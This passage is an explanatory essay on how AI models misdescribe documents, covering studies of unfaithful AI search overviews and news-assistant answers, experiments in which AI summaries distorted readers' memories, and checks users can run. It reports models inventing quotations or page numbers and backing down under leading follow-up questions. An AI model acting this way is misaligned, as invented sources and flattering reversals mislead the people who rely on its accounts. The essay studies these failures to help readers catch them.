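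Newer models haven't fixed every old failure. Gringras and Salahshoor, who didn't rerun any of the tests, write that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Some failures have nearly disappeared, and GPT-6 Astra almost never refuses to treat π as 462. But it still missed more than a third of Wu and Xiao's questions about redefined words when it lacked the definitions. The potemkin benchmark is good evidence that its seven models misused concepts they could define, but it doesn't show how often current models do this.

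Tests of old or cheap models can still be useful. A person with a free account may be using a weaker model than the one in the news, and a test of that weaker model is more useful to them. Anyone who publishes a paired test should give the model's exact name, the date and the reasoning setting, so that readers can judge whether the tested model matches the one they use.

### How common misdescription is in ordinary use

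Nobody has run a paired test on a sample of real requests, but two large studies show how often AI answers to everyday questions depart from their sources.

In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Xu and colleagues studied AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they submitted 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an overview. They split the overviews into claims and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compare 98,020 of the claims with the full text of the cited pages.

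| Result | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|
| Clearly or vaguely supported | 89.0 |
| Not in any cited page | 7.0 |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7 |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4 |

About one claim in nine was therefore unsupported, and 58 per cent of the overviews contained at least one such claim. Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98, so the grading looks sound.

The 11 per cent figure is probably too high. The researchers couldn't collect posts from sites like YouTube and Facebook, which many overviews cite, and some of the missing support may have been there. If every doubtful claim in those overviews was supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Weather searches were also hard to check because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

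The 2.7 per cent of contradicted claims come closest to misdescription. One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that "orbits the Moon". According to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. The model behind the overviews, a version of Google's Gemini, could almost certainly have explained what an orbit is. The researchers had no reason to ask, so this case, like nearly all the others, doesn't include both a definition and a description to compare.

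Most of the unsupported claims were facts that no cited page mentioned. The study did not check whether these claims were true. Some may be true and come from the model's training, but they would still be faithfulness errors.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the second study with the BBC. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. In its press release, EBU (2025) reports that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, and 20 per cent of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

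The 20 per cent figure is more relevant here, since a missing or misleading attribution doesn't mean that the model misread anything. Sourcing also accounts for most of the difference between the assistants. According to the full report by the EBU and BBC, Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, and significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent.

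The EBU and BBC participants evaluated these answers in the middle of 2025, and several generations of models have been released and replaced since. The share of answers with significant issues was already falling. ASIS, an association of security professionals, compares 51 per cent in an earlier BBC study with 37 per cent in this one. The second figure presumably covers only part of the new study, whose overall result was 45 per cent.

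The two studies' results should not be averaged, and neither should be quoted as the rate of misdescription. One counts single claims and the other counts whole answers, which have many more chances to contain an error. In both, the system had to find its own sources, whereas a person who uploads a contract has already supplied the source. Neither study tested definitions. A better estimate would need a random sample of chats in which people supplied a document, readers who know those documents, and a separate request to the same model for the definitions. AI companies have such chats, but using them would raise privacy problems.

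### Why people make poor checkers

Companies that sell unreliable summary tools usually expect users to catch the mistakes. Even users who have seen the original catch fewer than one might expect.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a short animated video of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. A day or two later, participants read a summary of the video and took a test with two options per question. Of the 328 people in the analysis, those whose summary had the right sign identified it correctly 83.6 per cent of the time, compared with 44.8 per cent for those whose summary had the wrong one, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The details of the study are in SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026).

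The participants correctly said whether the scene took place by day or by night 96.6 per cent of the time, so they hadn't simply forgotten the video. The summary had changed their memory of the one detail it got wrong.

A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), adds that the effect was the same for participants who were told that AI had written the summary, and that it didn't depend on their trust in AI or experience with it.

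The researchers made the misleading summaries by editing AI-written ones to put in the wrong sign, so the experiment shows how such an error affects a reader but can't show how often it occurs. They also looked at 20 unedited summaries by ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Two models and two short clips are a small sample for estimating a rate, and describing a video is a different task from summarising a text.

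Memory for a text may also be stronger or weaker than memory for a road sign that nobody had reason to notice. A lawyer who negotiated a clause will probably remember it. But someone who skimmed a 40-page report on Monday and reads a summary on Wednesday is much like the participants. The summary may already have changed the memory they check it against.

More effort by the reader helps somewhat. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident a day before they saw an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in such reports distorted what people remembered. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), by the same group, reports that actively reviewing the report gave people partial protection.

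General scepticism seems to help less. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw AI summaries with user reviews. They ranked the summaries below the reviews, but the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as their rankings implied. Warning people to distrust AI can't help much if they already distrust it and are swayed anyway.

A user can best check a summary with the document open. Reading the document beforehand isn't enough, since all the participants in Sim and colleagues' study had watched the video.

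### What a user can check

The subject is worth checking first, because an error there affects everything that follows. The biologist could ask the model, "Quote the sentences in the paper that state what is being aligned." A quotation about DNA would show that the summary has the wrong subject. The biologist still has to find the quoted sentence in the paper, because models have cited false page numbers for books supplied to them and may also invent quotations.

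Next, a user can check whether the document has its own definition of any word that the answer depends on. Capitalized terms in a contract strongly suggest that it does, as does a glossary or a section headed "Definitions" or "Scope". The user can also ask the model to quote the definition word for word. If the model replies that there is no definition, searching the file for the word takes a few seconds and is more reliable, particularly when the file is long and the model may have received only parts of it.

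If the document defines the term, the user should paste that definition beside the question, along with any exhibit or clause it refers to. Wu and Xiao found that a definition the model writes from its own knowledge is a poor substitute. Even the document's own wording doesn't fix every error and can cause new ones, so if adding it changes the answer, the user has to read the clause and decide which answer is right.

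Asking the model again is easy, but people tend to read too much into the result. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Matching answers are only weak evidence of correctness, because a model repeats many of its errors every time. Asking a second model is only slightly more informative, since different models often misread the same redefined words. A confident tone or a high stated confidence is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

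The wording of a follow-up question also matters. Asking "Are you sure this is about AI safety?" encourages the model to back down whether or not it was right, much as Karagila's question about an incorrect proof encouraged it to find a mistake. Asking "What field does this paper belong to, and which passages show it?" hints less at the answer the user expects, and it works best in a new chat, where the earlier summary can't influence the reply.

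These checks come from separate experiments, and no study has tested them together or measured how many errors they would catch. They also take time, so it makes sense to save them for statements that someone will act on or repeat. Someone who only wants to know whether a paper is worth reading is often better off reading the abstract than the summary.
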